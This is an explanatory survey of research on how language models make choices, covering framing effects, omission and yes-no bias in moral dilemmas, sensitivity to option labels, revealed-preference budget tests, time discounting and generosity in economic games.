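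The researchers also fitted the formulas of prospect theory to all these choices. With the stated odds, one version of the theory estimated $\sigma$ for people at 0.87, close to the values for most of the models. A second version fitted almost as well but gave 0.04, which would mean an extreme dislike of risk. Three pairs of gambles are too few to estimate $\sigma$ reliably. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* adds that framing effects in people change when probabilities are low, so results from one set of gambles may not hold for another.

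### Training for mathematics

The commercial models differ in too many ways to tell what separates the two groups. Open models allow a closer comparison, because some developers release a conversational and a reasoning version from the same family. Ge and colleagues compared the two versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 30B and Olmo 3 7B. Each conversational version behaved like the other conversational models, while each version trained for mathematical reasoning chose much more like the payoff maximiser.

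Olmo's developers also publish checkpoints from the stages of post-training. The difference between the conversational and reasoning versions was already present after the first stage, in which the model learns from example answers. The later stages had no systematic effect when the prompt stated the odds. The conversational version had started from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, so training on a different set of examples was enough to stop it maximising payoff.

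This is good evidence that post-training strongly affects how a model handles gambles, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mathematical skill. A reasoning model also writes out intermediate steps, so it can calculate an average before choosing. Asking the conversational models for a brief mathematical explanation didn't have the same effect, and often made their choices less like the payoff maximiser's than asking for a single sentence did. But the prompt asked for a letter plus an explanation, and a model that writes the letter first can't use the calculation to choose it.

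### Whether the effect comes from human language

Models from several companies shift in the same direction as people when outcomes are losses instead of gains. An obvious explanation, which Payne (2025) argues for in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, is that they learned this from human writing. Payne wrote new stories about business, careers, sport and international conflict, and gave them to five models, two of which reasoned before answering. Every story offered a choice between half a point for certain, an even chance of one point, and a one-in-four chance of two points. All three options averaged half a point, so comparing averages could not settle the choice.

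The effect depended heavily on the story. In a border dispute, the models chose the safe option, negotiation, 67.5 percent of the time when the story described an opportunity and 25.2 percent of the time when it described a threat to the country's territory. The wording made almost no difference in a story about a company merger. The effect was reversed in a story about changing careers, where the models chose the safe job 87.2 percent of the time when their industry was declining and 41.6 percent of the time when new opportunities were opening up.

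Payne takes this variety as evidence that the models had not simply memorised prospect theory, since they would otherwise have gambled in every scenario worded as a loss. He thinks they learned how people talk and reason in each kind of situation. The career result fits this idea, because advice to someone in a dying industry usually favours a secure job. However, he had no human participants, so it is unclear whether people would show the same reversal.

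The two reasoning models showed framing effects about as often as the others. In one military story worded as a loss, OpenAI's o3 calculated that all three options had the same average outcome and then chose to send forces. After the same calculation in a story worded as a gain, it chose to negotiate. This supports the suggestion that reasoning helps less when the average outcomes are equal.

Some of Payne's stories change more than the wording, though. In the sports story, the score is tied with two minutes left in the gain version, while the team trails by 15 points in the loss version. The models chose the most cautious play 88.8 percent of the time when tied and the most aggressive play 85.6 percent of the time when trailing. A coach would also play these two games differently, so this effect, the largest in the study, is weak evidence about framing. The military stories give a better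 estimate because the situation changes less between versions.

Payne also removed the stories and gave o3 and GPT-4o the choice in mathematical symbols. Both models almost always rated the three options equally good, whether the starting point was zero or below it. When they had to pick one, they picked the certain option every time in both versions. He concludes that the bias comes from the language, because it disappeared when he removed the words.

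This conclusion is weaker because the symbols defined the value of a change as equal to its size, which amounts to an instruction to be neutral about risk. A model that follows that instruction and finds three equal averages has to call the options equal. The forced version is a little more informative because the instruction didn't cover how to break a tie. But the only sign of a loss was a negative starting number, which the definition made irrelevant. A fairer test would state amounts of money in bare numbers and leave the attitude to risk open.

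Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, compared how framing affects people and models in more ordinary language. They took 1,000 clearly positive or negative sentences from Amazon reviews and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite tone to each. For instance, it added a remark about learning to spend wisely to a complaint about wasted money. Five people and eleven post-trained models then judged whether each new sentence was positive or negative overall.

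The models tended to change their judgment on the same sentences as people, with correlations of 0.52 or more. For nearly all the models, as for people, adding something positive to a negative sentence swayed the judgment more than adding a complaint to a positive one. Models and people sometimes disagreed, as when people still called "I love it! But it's too expensive" positive but GPT-5-mini called it negative.

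This is evidence that models weigh good and bad news in a sentence somewhat as people do, which could contribute to framing effects in choices. But the added clauses contain new information. A high price is a drawback, so a reader who changes their mind after learning about it hasn't violated invariance. The models also judged tone rather than choosing between risks.

Human text is still the most likely origin of the effect, because the models shift the same way as people and were not built to do so. Post-training seems to determine much of the effect's size. Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 79 points is well above the 50 points in the original human data, and the Olmo comparison shows that post-training can greatly change a model's attitude to gambles. None of these experiments tested a base model, so they can't show how large the effect is before post-training.

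A researcher could easily test this by ending the disease problem with an unfinished sentence, such as "Most of the students chose Program", and comparing the probabilities of the two letters under each wording. Suppose a base model gave the sure program 72 percent under gain wording and 22 percent under loss wording. Those figures would exactly match the choices of students in the 1981 study, so the inconsistency would be the students' and not the model's. The same probabilities would be a fault in an assistant, because a person who asks it which program to choose wants an answer that doesn't depend on the wording.

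## Moral dilemmas: the effect of question form and option labels

Irrelevant details can influence a model's answer more in a moral dilemma than in a choice between gambles with different average payoffs, because the model can calculate which gamble is better but not whether to break a rule to help a stranger. Researchers test for this influence by changing the question, the option labels or what happens by default, while keeping the people and outcomes in the dilemma the same.

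### Omission bias and yes-no bias

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four post-trained models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the dilemmas set the better overall outcome against a moral rule, such as one about medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as one about saving water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in the group dilemmas. In the other thirteen, they chose inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a rule.

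This is omission bias, a preference for harm that results from doing nothing over similar harm that results from acting, which people also have. Researchers can measure it by changing what happens by default. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) uses the example of a driver who has badly injured a deer. In one version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver says so. In the other, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A driver who thinks the deer should be put down will speak up only in the first version, while one who keeps quiet in both lets the default decide whether the deer is put down.

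A different habit can look the same. If acting is always the "yes" answer, a model that favours inaction and a model that favours the word "no" will give identical replies. Yes-no bias is a tendency to give the same word whichever way the question is put. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates it with someone who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem:

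- **Do you leave the meeting to help?** "No" means staying on the call.
- **Do you stay in the meeting instead of helping?** "No" means leaving it.

A model that answers "no" to both questions has recommended opposite acts in the same situation.

In a second, preregistered study, Cheung and colleagues rewrote their dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports 490 participants. Dolan (2025), who describes the published version in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, gives 474. The models showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. In the preprint, which covers an earlier set of models, only GPT-4o did not lean toward "no".

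The third study used everyday conflicts adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. Asking about not doing something, instead of doing it, shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. The four models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

404 Media also gives figures for omission bias in questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it didn't. A model that always chose inaction would have scored 0 and 100 percent, so these models lean toward helping as well as toward doing nothing. How altruistic they look also depends on the default, since they would have seemed no more altruistic than people if helping had required action in every question.

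Lee and colleagues tested eight other post-trained models on 218 pairs of scenarios like the one about the deer. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose inaction in both versions least often, in 6 percent of pairs, and Gemma 3 12B most often, in 55 percent. Within each family, larger models had lower rates. For example, the rate was 49 percent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 11 percent with 70 billion. But Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to act in both versions 23 percent of the time, so its low rate partly reflects a bias toward action.

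Inaction was the "no" answer in every version, so the test cannot separate omission bias from a tendency to answer "no". The researchers also selected scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when told to reason from different moral philosophies. The average rate was 30 percent on these scenarios but about 17 percent on a random sample from the full pool.

### Evidence that chat training is the source

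In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Maier told Dolan that these biases came from training the model toward what the company and its users considered good behaviour.

The comparison is useful because the versions of the model differ mainly in their later training. Centaur is a useful control because it shows that fine-tuning in itself doesn't produce the biases. However, the study covers only one model family, and a base model can look unbiased because it barely responds to the question. A model that gave "yes" and "no" equal probability in every dilemma would show neither bias, but it would also have no moral preferences. Ruling this out would require evidence that the base model's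 answers depended on the content of the dilemmas.

Other comparisons of base and tuned models have mixed results. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) finds that the tendency to call a harmful outcome more intentional than a good one is stronger in the tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) concludes that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining, though it studied older models and a different set of biases. Chat training is still the most likely source of the lean toward "no", because people hardly show this lean, so models are unlikely to learn it from predicting human writing. Omission bias is common in people, so pretraining could well contribute to it.

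### Self-driving cars and relabelled options

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked the public what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In a typical dilemma, the car can drive on and kill three elderly pedestrians crossing on red, or swerve into a barrier and kill the two adults and a boy inside it. By varying the victims over many dilemmas, researchers can estimate how much factors such as age, sex, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives affect the choice.

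*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on moral dilemmas. The models broadly agreed with people on saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from human preferences in other ways. Takemoto also suggested that models might be more uncompromising than people.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reproduced the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model then almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

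A model that always picks the same label should show no preferences, so Oh and Demberg checked how the dilemmas had been generated. For six traits, one side appeared under "Case 1" about three times as often as the other. In the choices between passengers and pedestrians, and between swerving and driving on, the same side was under "Case 1" every time. A model that favoured one label would therefore seem to have strong preferences about who should live, and those preferences would reverse if it favoured the other label.

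They rebalanced the dilemmas and tried 16 versions of the prompt, which varied the labels, order, punctuation and small details of wording. They also wrote dilemmas without a conflict, in which one option killed the pedestrians and the other killed no one. The last two columns of the table average over eight prompts each.

| Model | Answers changed by letter labels (%) | Same answer in all 16 versions (%) | Correct without a conflict, "Case" labels (%) | Correct without a conflict, letter labels (%) |
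|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53 | 0 | 90 | 51 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 0.01 | 88 | 81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 1.3 | 94 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | 12.6 | 99 | 94 |

All four models are post-trained. With letter labels, Llama 2 7B was at chance even when one option killed nobody, so its answers to the real dilemmas are almost no evidence of its values. The 70-billion-parameter model could clearly do the task but still changed a fifth of its answers when the labels changed. Some of those changes probably came from randomness in how the researchers sampled the answers.

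Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld. This is right for Llama 2 and for detailed claims about whom a model would save. On the rebalanced dilemmas, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still had preferences on several traits, but many of these differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported. Oh and Demberg ran the rewording tests only on open models, so those tests don't show how stable GPT-4's preferences were.

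Their most useful result comes from dilemmas in which the victims differed in only one trait. For each change to the prompt, they compared the model's answers to the original prompt, the changed prompt, and the changed prompt with letter labels. They counted a choice as unstable unless all three answers agreed. A model that guessed at random would be unstable 75 percent of the time. The table gives the figures for Llama 3.1 70B.

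| Choice | Unstable when the options swap places (%) | Average over seven changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 4 | 16 |
| More or fewer lives | 16 | 22 |
| Higher or lower social status | 39 | 45 |
| Young or old | 73 | 59 |
| Fit or unfit | 78 | 59 |
| Women or men | 76 | 70 |

The model mostly kept favouring humans over pets and more lives over fewer. When the victims differed only in age, fitness or sex, its choices were about as unstable as guesses when the options were swapped. Even its most stable choices became unstable when "Case 2" came before "Case 1", with instability of 54 percent for species and 73 percent for number of lives. Reversed labels are rare in ordinary text and also lowered the model's accuracy on the letter-labelled dilemmas without a conflict, so the model may have mixed up which label went with which option.

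The study did not test the reworded prompts on people. Human answers to such dilemmas also vary. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, found that they shift with the person's perspective and with whether the person decides intuitively. But those changes affect how someone approaches the problem, whereas a new label does not change the problem.

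### Ranking moral violations

A model could be sensitive to labels and still rank moral values in a sensible order. Wasson, Song and colleagues tested five models for such a ranking between January and April 2026 in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). They used one-sentence stories, taken from an earlier psychology study, that describe violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The model read two stories and answered with the number of the morally worse one. In one pair, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel in one story, and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team in the other.

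Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers sorted the stories into six blocks, from the most to the least severe, and presented each block in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 for the five models. They read the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer, with reasoning switched off, and applied two tests:

1. **One ranking fits.** For every pair, the model gives at least 50 percent probability to the violation that stands higher in a single ranking.
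2. **One ranking fits decisively.** The same ranking holds, but with at least 90 percent probability for every pair.

| Model | One ranking fits (of 12 sets) | Fits decisively (of 12 sets) | Same result in both orders (of 6 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |

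In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking, far more than chance would produce, since only 0.24 percent of the possible patterns of 21 choices form a ranking. The fit was decisive in only 8 sets. This second test is harsh, because a single hesitant pair is enough to fail it, and a chooser can reasonably be unsure whether cheating at cards is worse than pressing a girlfriend to convert. A looser model, in which choices come from a mixture of several rankings, fitted only 13 sets.

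Presentation order has a more damaging effect. In 26 of the 30 blocks, swapping the two stories in each pair changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. In one block, Grok treated physical harm as the worst violation in the first order and the second least bad after the swap, and most of the other principles also moved to the opposite end of the ranking.

GPT-5.2 was much steadier than these totals suggest. In the three blocks where its ranking changed, only neighbouring principles, such as authority and sanctity, swapped places. Of its three blocks with the same result in both orders, two produced identical rankings, and in the third its choices failed the test in the same way twice. DeepSeek's only matching block was also a repeated failure. Only two of the 30 blocks, both GPT-5.2's, therefore gave the same complete ranking in both orders.

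Averaging each model's 12 sets hides this variation. It gave every model except Llama 4 a clean ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people rank them. Wasson and colleagues call this an artifact and write that the averaged rankings match none of the individual sets. That is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but in the paper's own results, GPT-5.2's fourth block has the same ranking as its average, in both orders.

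A stable ranking of these stories may not be a ranking of moral principles. In every block, people rated the stories of physical harm as more severe than the stories of disloyalty. On a five-point scale, for example, the squirrel story scored 3.2 and the bake sale story 1.9. A model that ranks the squirrel story first may be recognising the worse act without holding a general view about care and loyalty. The researchers also did not test people, although they cite earlier work in which human moral judgments were transitive.

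### Which moral choices hold

The choices that stayed the same in these experiments had one clearly worse option, while close calls changed with the order and labels of the options. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found the same pattern in ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang gave the models 20 dilemmas, nearly all with the story texts from Cheung and colleagues' materials, and asked separately whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it. Separate acceptability ratings measured how strongly each model leaned toward one side of each dilemma. The two answers were usually consistent when the ratings showed a strong leaning, but often conflicted when the model was nearly undecided.

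Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning answered "no" to both questions so often that its support for a course of action was 91 points lower when "yes" meant support than when "no" did. Huang could score only part of its answers, however. Printing "no" before "yes" in the instruction cut the gap to 49 points. With reasoning on and the original order, the gap was about 21 points.

Some newer models had a different bias, toward endorsing whatever the question proposed, even when they answered with letters instead of "yes" and "no". The bias was strongest in GPT-5.6 Luna, at 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. But when Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of only replacing "approve" with "oppose", the figure fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

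Removing the fixed answers helps more than trying to correct for each bias. Huang also asked the models to state in their own words what they would do, and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of replies, and they never disagreed about its direction. Across the dilemmas, these decisions correlated strongly with the acceptability ratings, typically at 0.87. Newer models therefore have fairly stable leanings on familiar dilemmas, though their answers to a single yes-or-no question can be misleading about them.

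Huang's rewordings left the stories unchanged, so this stability doesn't extend to changes in what happens by default, where omission bias appears. The evidence supports treating a model's choice as a moral preference when one option is plainly worse, such as saving pets instead of humans or a few lives instead of many. The larger models mostly choose consistently in these cases. A single forced answer about whether to save the young or the old, or whether disrespect for authority is worse than a breach of sanctity, isn't enough evidence of a preference.

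## Spending a budget and waiting for a reward

A forced choice between two options shows only which one the chooser picked. Economists learn more by giving people a budget and changing the prices, because each purchase shows that the buyers preferred it to everything else they could have bought for the same money. With enough purchases, economists can check whether any set of preferences would explain them all.

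### Purchases that contradict each other

Suppose a shopper has $10 a week. In the first week apples cost $2 and rolls cost $1, and the shopper buys four apples and two rolls. In the second week apples cost $1 and rolls cost $2, and the shopper buys two apples and four rolls. Each week, the basket the shopper bought cost $10, and the other week's basket would have cost $8.

In the first week, the shopper bought the apple-heavy basket but could have bought the roll-heavy one and had $2 left over, so the shopper must prefer the apple-heavy basket. In the second week, the shopper bought the roll-heavy basket when the apple-heavy one would have left $2, which implies the opposite preference. Nobody who always wants more food can have preferences that explain both purchases.

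The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions. A buyer who chooses a basket reveals a preference for it over every other basket they could have afforded. A buyer who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C also reveals one for A over C. The axiom requires that such a buyer never choose C when A would have cost less.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when some utility function gives each purchased basket the highest utility of all the affordable baskets. This function can always be chosen to be continuous, increasing and concave. Concave roughly means that extra units never add more utility than earlier ones did. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if purchases satisfy the axiom, no further test of the same purchases can show the chooser to be irrational in this sense.

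Afriat's theorem also turns the question into arithmetic. For each purchase $t$, one looks for a utility $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$, the value of an extra dollar, such that for every other purchase $s$

$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t \,(\text{cost of basket } s - \text{cost of basket } t),$$

with both costs at the prices of purchase $t$. For the shopper, the first week's prices require $u_2 - u_1 \le -2\lambda_1$, so the roll-heavy basket must have the lower utility. The second week's prices require $u_1 - u_2 \le -2\lambda_2$, so it must have the higher one. No numbers satisfy both conditions.

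The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. To calculate it, we shrink the budgets used to work out what the buyer could have afforded until the contradictions disappear. The shopper's contradictions disappear at 80 percent, because the $8 basket then no longer leaves any money over, so the index is 0.8. It is as if the shopper had wasted up to a fifth of the money. If the other basket had cost $9 in the second week, the index would have been 0.9, because breaking one link is enough to end a cycle.

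### How GPT spent its points

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this kind of test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the conversational model then behind ChatGPT. In each run, the model completed 25 tasks, dividing 100 points between two goods at random prices. The researchers did 100 runs in each of four domains. They also tested 347 Americans, split among the standard version and two variations. The table gives average efficiency scores, and the human scores are from the standard version.

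| Choice | People | GPT | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, 11 fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, GPT scored higher than people in every domain, and between 81 and 95 of its 100 runs contained no contradiction. It was clearly not spending at random, since 99.9 percent of simulated random shoppers violated the axiom.

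The standard prompt stated how many units one point would buy. The reworded prompt stated how many points one unit would cost. The budgets were the same, but GPT's scores fell considerably. GPT almost stopped responding to prices when it divided money between assets or dates. When it divided money between itself and a stranger, it tended to buy more of whatever cost more. Its scores also fell when it had to pick one of 11 fixed ways to spend the points. People's scores fell too, but by less.

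A high score doesn't require any opinion about the goods. A one-line program that always spends half its budget on each good gets a perfect score. With $10, it would buy 2.5 apples and 5 rolls in the shopper's first week, and 5 apples and 2.5 rolls in the second. Each basket would have cost $12.50 at the other week's prices, which is over budget, so the purchases don't conflict. Spending half on each good maximizes the product of the two quantities at any prices, so the program behaves as if that product were its utility.

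GPT may have followed a rule that was nearly as simple. Chen and colleagues fitted its choices with utility functions that rank amounts $x$ and $y$ by

$$\alpha x^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, y^{\rho}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on one good and $\rho$ sets how readily the chooser swaps one good for the other. People's weights depended on the domain, and they gave their own money a weight of 0.735 against a stranger's 0.265. GPT's weights were between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four domains, and its values of $\rho$ were between 0.47 and 0.52.

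If both numbers are exactly 0.5, the best plan is to divide the points in proportion to how many units a point buys. For example, when a point buys two units of meat or one of tomatoes, 67 points go to meat and 33 to tomatoes. This rule doesn't depend on what the goods are. If GPT used it, that would explain why it did so much worse with the new wording, which no longer showed the numbers the rule needs. The fitted values don't prove that GPT used the rule, but they suggest that its near-perfect scores had little to do with any view about meat, money or strangers.

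The researchers suspect that in the unfamiliar versions GPT used phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split" and "all or nothing". Always splitting the points exactly in half would have scored 1, so GPT can't have done that consistently. If the researchers are right, part of the inconsistency comes from text prediction itself, but they did not test a base model.

### Expected utility and the effect of reasoning

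Budget tests check only whether some utility function exists. Expected-utility theory adds that a chooser should value a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a chooser values gambles this way exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. These include completeness, transitivity and continuity. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

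The remaining axiom, independence, requires that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles never reverse their order. Take a choice between $3,500 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $5,000. Now suppose that in either case there is first a 75 percent chance of getting nothing. The choice becomes a 25 percent chance of $3,500 or a 20 percent chance of $5,000. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, a chooser who preferred the certain amount must prefer the 25 percent chance, because both sides have simply been divided by four:

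$$u(3500) > 0.8\,u(5000) \quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.25\,u(3500) > 0.2\,u(5000)$$

Many people switch in choices like this, because the smaller prize has lost the appeal of being certain.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests several families of models on all four axioms. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering, and often failed without reasoning. But some of the tests included instructions about what goal to pursue, so a good score partly reflects following instructions. A model that chooses the option with the highest average payoff also satisfies all four axioms automatically, because it is maximising expected utility with each dollar worth the same.

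When it reasoned, the small model Qwen3 4B switched from a sure amount to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure amount. The reasoning models in the earlier gambling experiments also usually chose the option with the higher average payoff. Qwen3 4B's consistency on gambles may therefore come from calculating average payoffs rather than from its own attitude to risk.

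Qwen3 did not choose by calculation alone. Given a bet with a known 50 percent chance of winning and one with unknown odds, it strongly preferred the known odds. Andrews notes that some people might want this caution in a system that faces real uncertainty. A prompt asking Qwen3 to feel fear made it refuse nearly every gamble, however favourable. Fear does not change the payoffs, but a model told to act afraid is arguably following instructions when it refuses.

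Nearly all the models that Buchanan and Foster tested ranked portfolios consistently without reasoning first. Tak and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that using models without a reasoning stage in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded".

### A small sum soon or a large sum later

Choices over time also have no right answer in general, since people differ in how much they mind waiting. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Each model answered 960 prompts. These combined three larger sums ($100,000, $300,000 and $500,000), eight descriptions of the situation, two kinds of label, both orders of the options and ten time settings. Nine of the time settings were limits ranging from one month to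 50 years, and the tenth had no limit.

The table shows how often five of the models chose to wait when the prompt set no time limit.

| Model | Waited, larger sum listed second (%) | Waited, larger sum listed first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96 | 92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 83 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 92 | 100 |

Haiku and Sonnet mostly picked whichever option came second, though their averages over both orders (Haiku waited 62 percent of the time and Sonnet 55 percent) look like mild patience. The other three models did lean toward waiting.

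Even a consistent preference is weak evidence of how these models discount the future. Waiting ten years for $100,000 instead of taking $20,000 after six months earns more than 18 percent a year, so waiting is attractive to anyone with a lower discount rate. GPT-5.4's answers were more informative because it waited for $100,000 in 62.5 percent of prompts and for the two larger sums every time.

The time limits create cases that do have a right answer. If only the results after one, two or five years count, the $20,000 will have arrived and the larger sum will not. Opus, Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the $20,000 in all or nearly all of these cases. Qwen3 4B Instruct took it half the time because it nearly always chose the option listed first. Swapping the order changed its answer in at least 94 percent of pairs.

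The researchers argue that the Claude models follow a crude cutoff, taking the early money whenever the limit is under ten years, rather than reasoning about what can arrive in time. But the larger sum arrives after exactly ten years, so correct reasoning would produce the same cutoff, and these prompts can't show which one the models used. A more informative result is that Sonnet answered correctly when the time limit settled the question but chose mostly by position when nothing did. Similarly, models in the moral dilemmas were consistent only when one option was clearly worse.

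Rios-Sialer and colleagues also measured discount rates with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between less money today and more money later. Psychologists usually describe such choices with the formula

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $V$ is what an amount $A$ is worth today if it arrives in $D$ days, and a larger $k$ means more impatience. People in an earlier study had a $k$ of about 0.013, which makes $100 in 30 days worth $72 today. Claude and Gemini had a $k$ of 0.0016, which makes it worth $95. Qwen3 4B, at 0.0025, was also much more patient than people.

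The researchers then varied the later sum offered to two small Qwen3 models until their answers changed. A model with a steady discount rate would switch at about the same $k$ in every question. For the 4B model, the median $k$ was 0.018 and the highest was 0.657, so it looked more patient than people by one method and less patient by the other.

The 4B model did worse when it wrote out its reasoning. In 17 of the 27 questions, the researchers could not change its answer with any delayed sum up to 20 times the immediate amount. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, explaining that it might have immediate needs. So the small models had no stable discount rate. The researchers did not report the same search for Claude or Gemini. Those models' questionnaire scores are weaker evidence because each rests on only 27 fixed choices.

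The models named here were more patient on the questionnaire than one would expect from a predictor that simply reproduced people's choices. Their patience could come from post-training, which all of them have had, or from written advice about saving, in which people praise waiting more than they practise it.

### From one task to another

A preference is more useful to know about if it also predicts choices in other situations. Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude to risk in a single number, $\beta$. They gave a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, the utility

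$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

All twelve models were averse to risk, with values of $\beta$ from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 6 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 40. By these estimates, Qwen3 would take the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

But the strength of a preference depended on which other options were available. When the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other often shifted. Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.122 out of 1 on this test, the score it would get if the odds changed fifteenfold. Such a shift reverses the choice only when the two original portfolios are close in value. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether a model's attitude to risk carries over to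 decisions other than portfolios, or stays the same when the model reasons before choosing.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, put a similar question about generosity and concern for the environment. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen short choice tasks, such as dividing money with another person or giving some up for an environmental benefit. The models also played three games with a scripted partner, whose strategy the prompt disclosed:

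- **Public goods game.** Each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but raises the two players' total earnings.
- **Collective-risk game.** If the players contribute too little together, they may lose part of what they kept.
- **Common-pool game.** The players draw on a shared resource that collapses if they take too much.

The researchers used the same utility function for the tasks and the games. Apart from a constant scale, it is

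$$U = \theta_m\,[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y] - \theta_{eq}\,|X - Y| + \theta_{env}E$$

Here $X$ is the model's own earnings, $Y$ is the partner's earnings and $E$ is the effect on the environment. $\theta_a$ measures altruism, from 0 for a model that gives weight only to its own earnings to 1 for one that gives weight only to the partner's. The other weights cover money in general, the environment and the gap between the players. The estimates allowed for mistakes, short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last move, so that a mistake would not count as selfishness.

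In the short tasks, all three models valued the partner's earnings about as much as their own. GPT-3.5 did much the same when it divided points with a stranger in 2023. But in the games, the three models' altruism was close to zero, and they gave the environment much less weight than in the short tasks. Poor planning can't explain the difference, because it remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves in that round than their answers to the short tasks predicted.

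The difference may result from text prediction, because people write about sharing money as a time to be generous and about games as something to win. But the study compared no base models and worded each game in only one way, so it can't confirm this. In people, scores on several of these short tasks do predict choices with real money.

Preferences carried over better from one game to another. The researchers gave the models 23 personas with different written priorities, fitted the utility function in one game and used it to predict choices in another. In most cases, this predicted the model's move at least as well as assuming that it pursued its written priorities perfectly. Some of this success came from the experiment's design, because the prompts for both games included the same priorities. But the result suggests that the best way to predict how a model will handle a shared resource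 is to watch it in a similar game, rather than ask it how it would divide $100.

### Consistent choices and bad objectives

Andrews proposes training models with the efficiency index and similar measures, penalising a model when its choices contradict each other. This needs no human ratings, because the contradictions can be found in the model's own answers. The penalty would push the model toward having some objective, but would not determine which one. Andrews warns that a model could pass every consistency test and still pursue a terrible objective.

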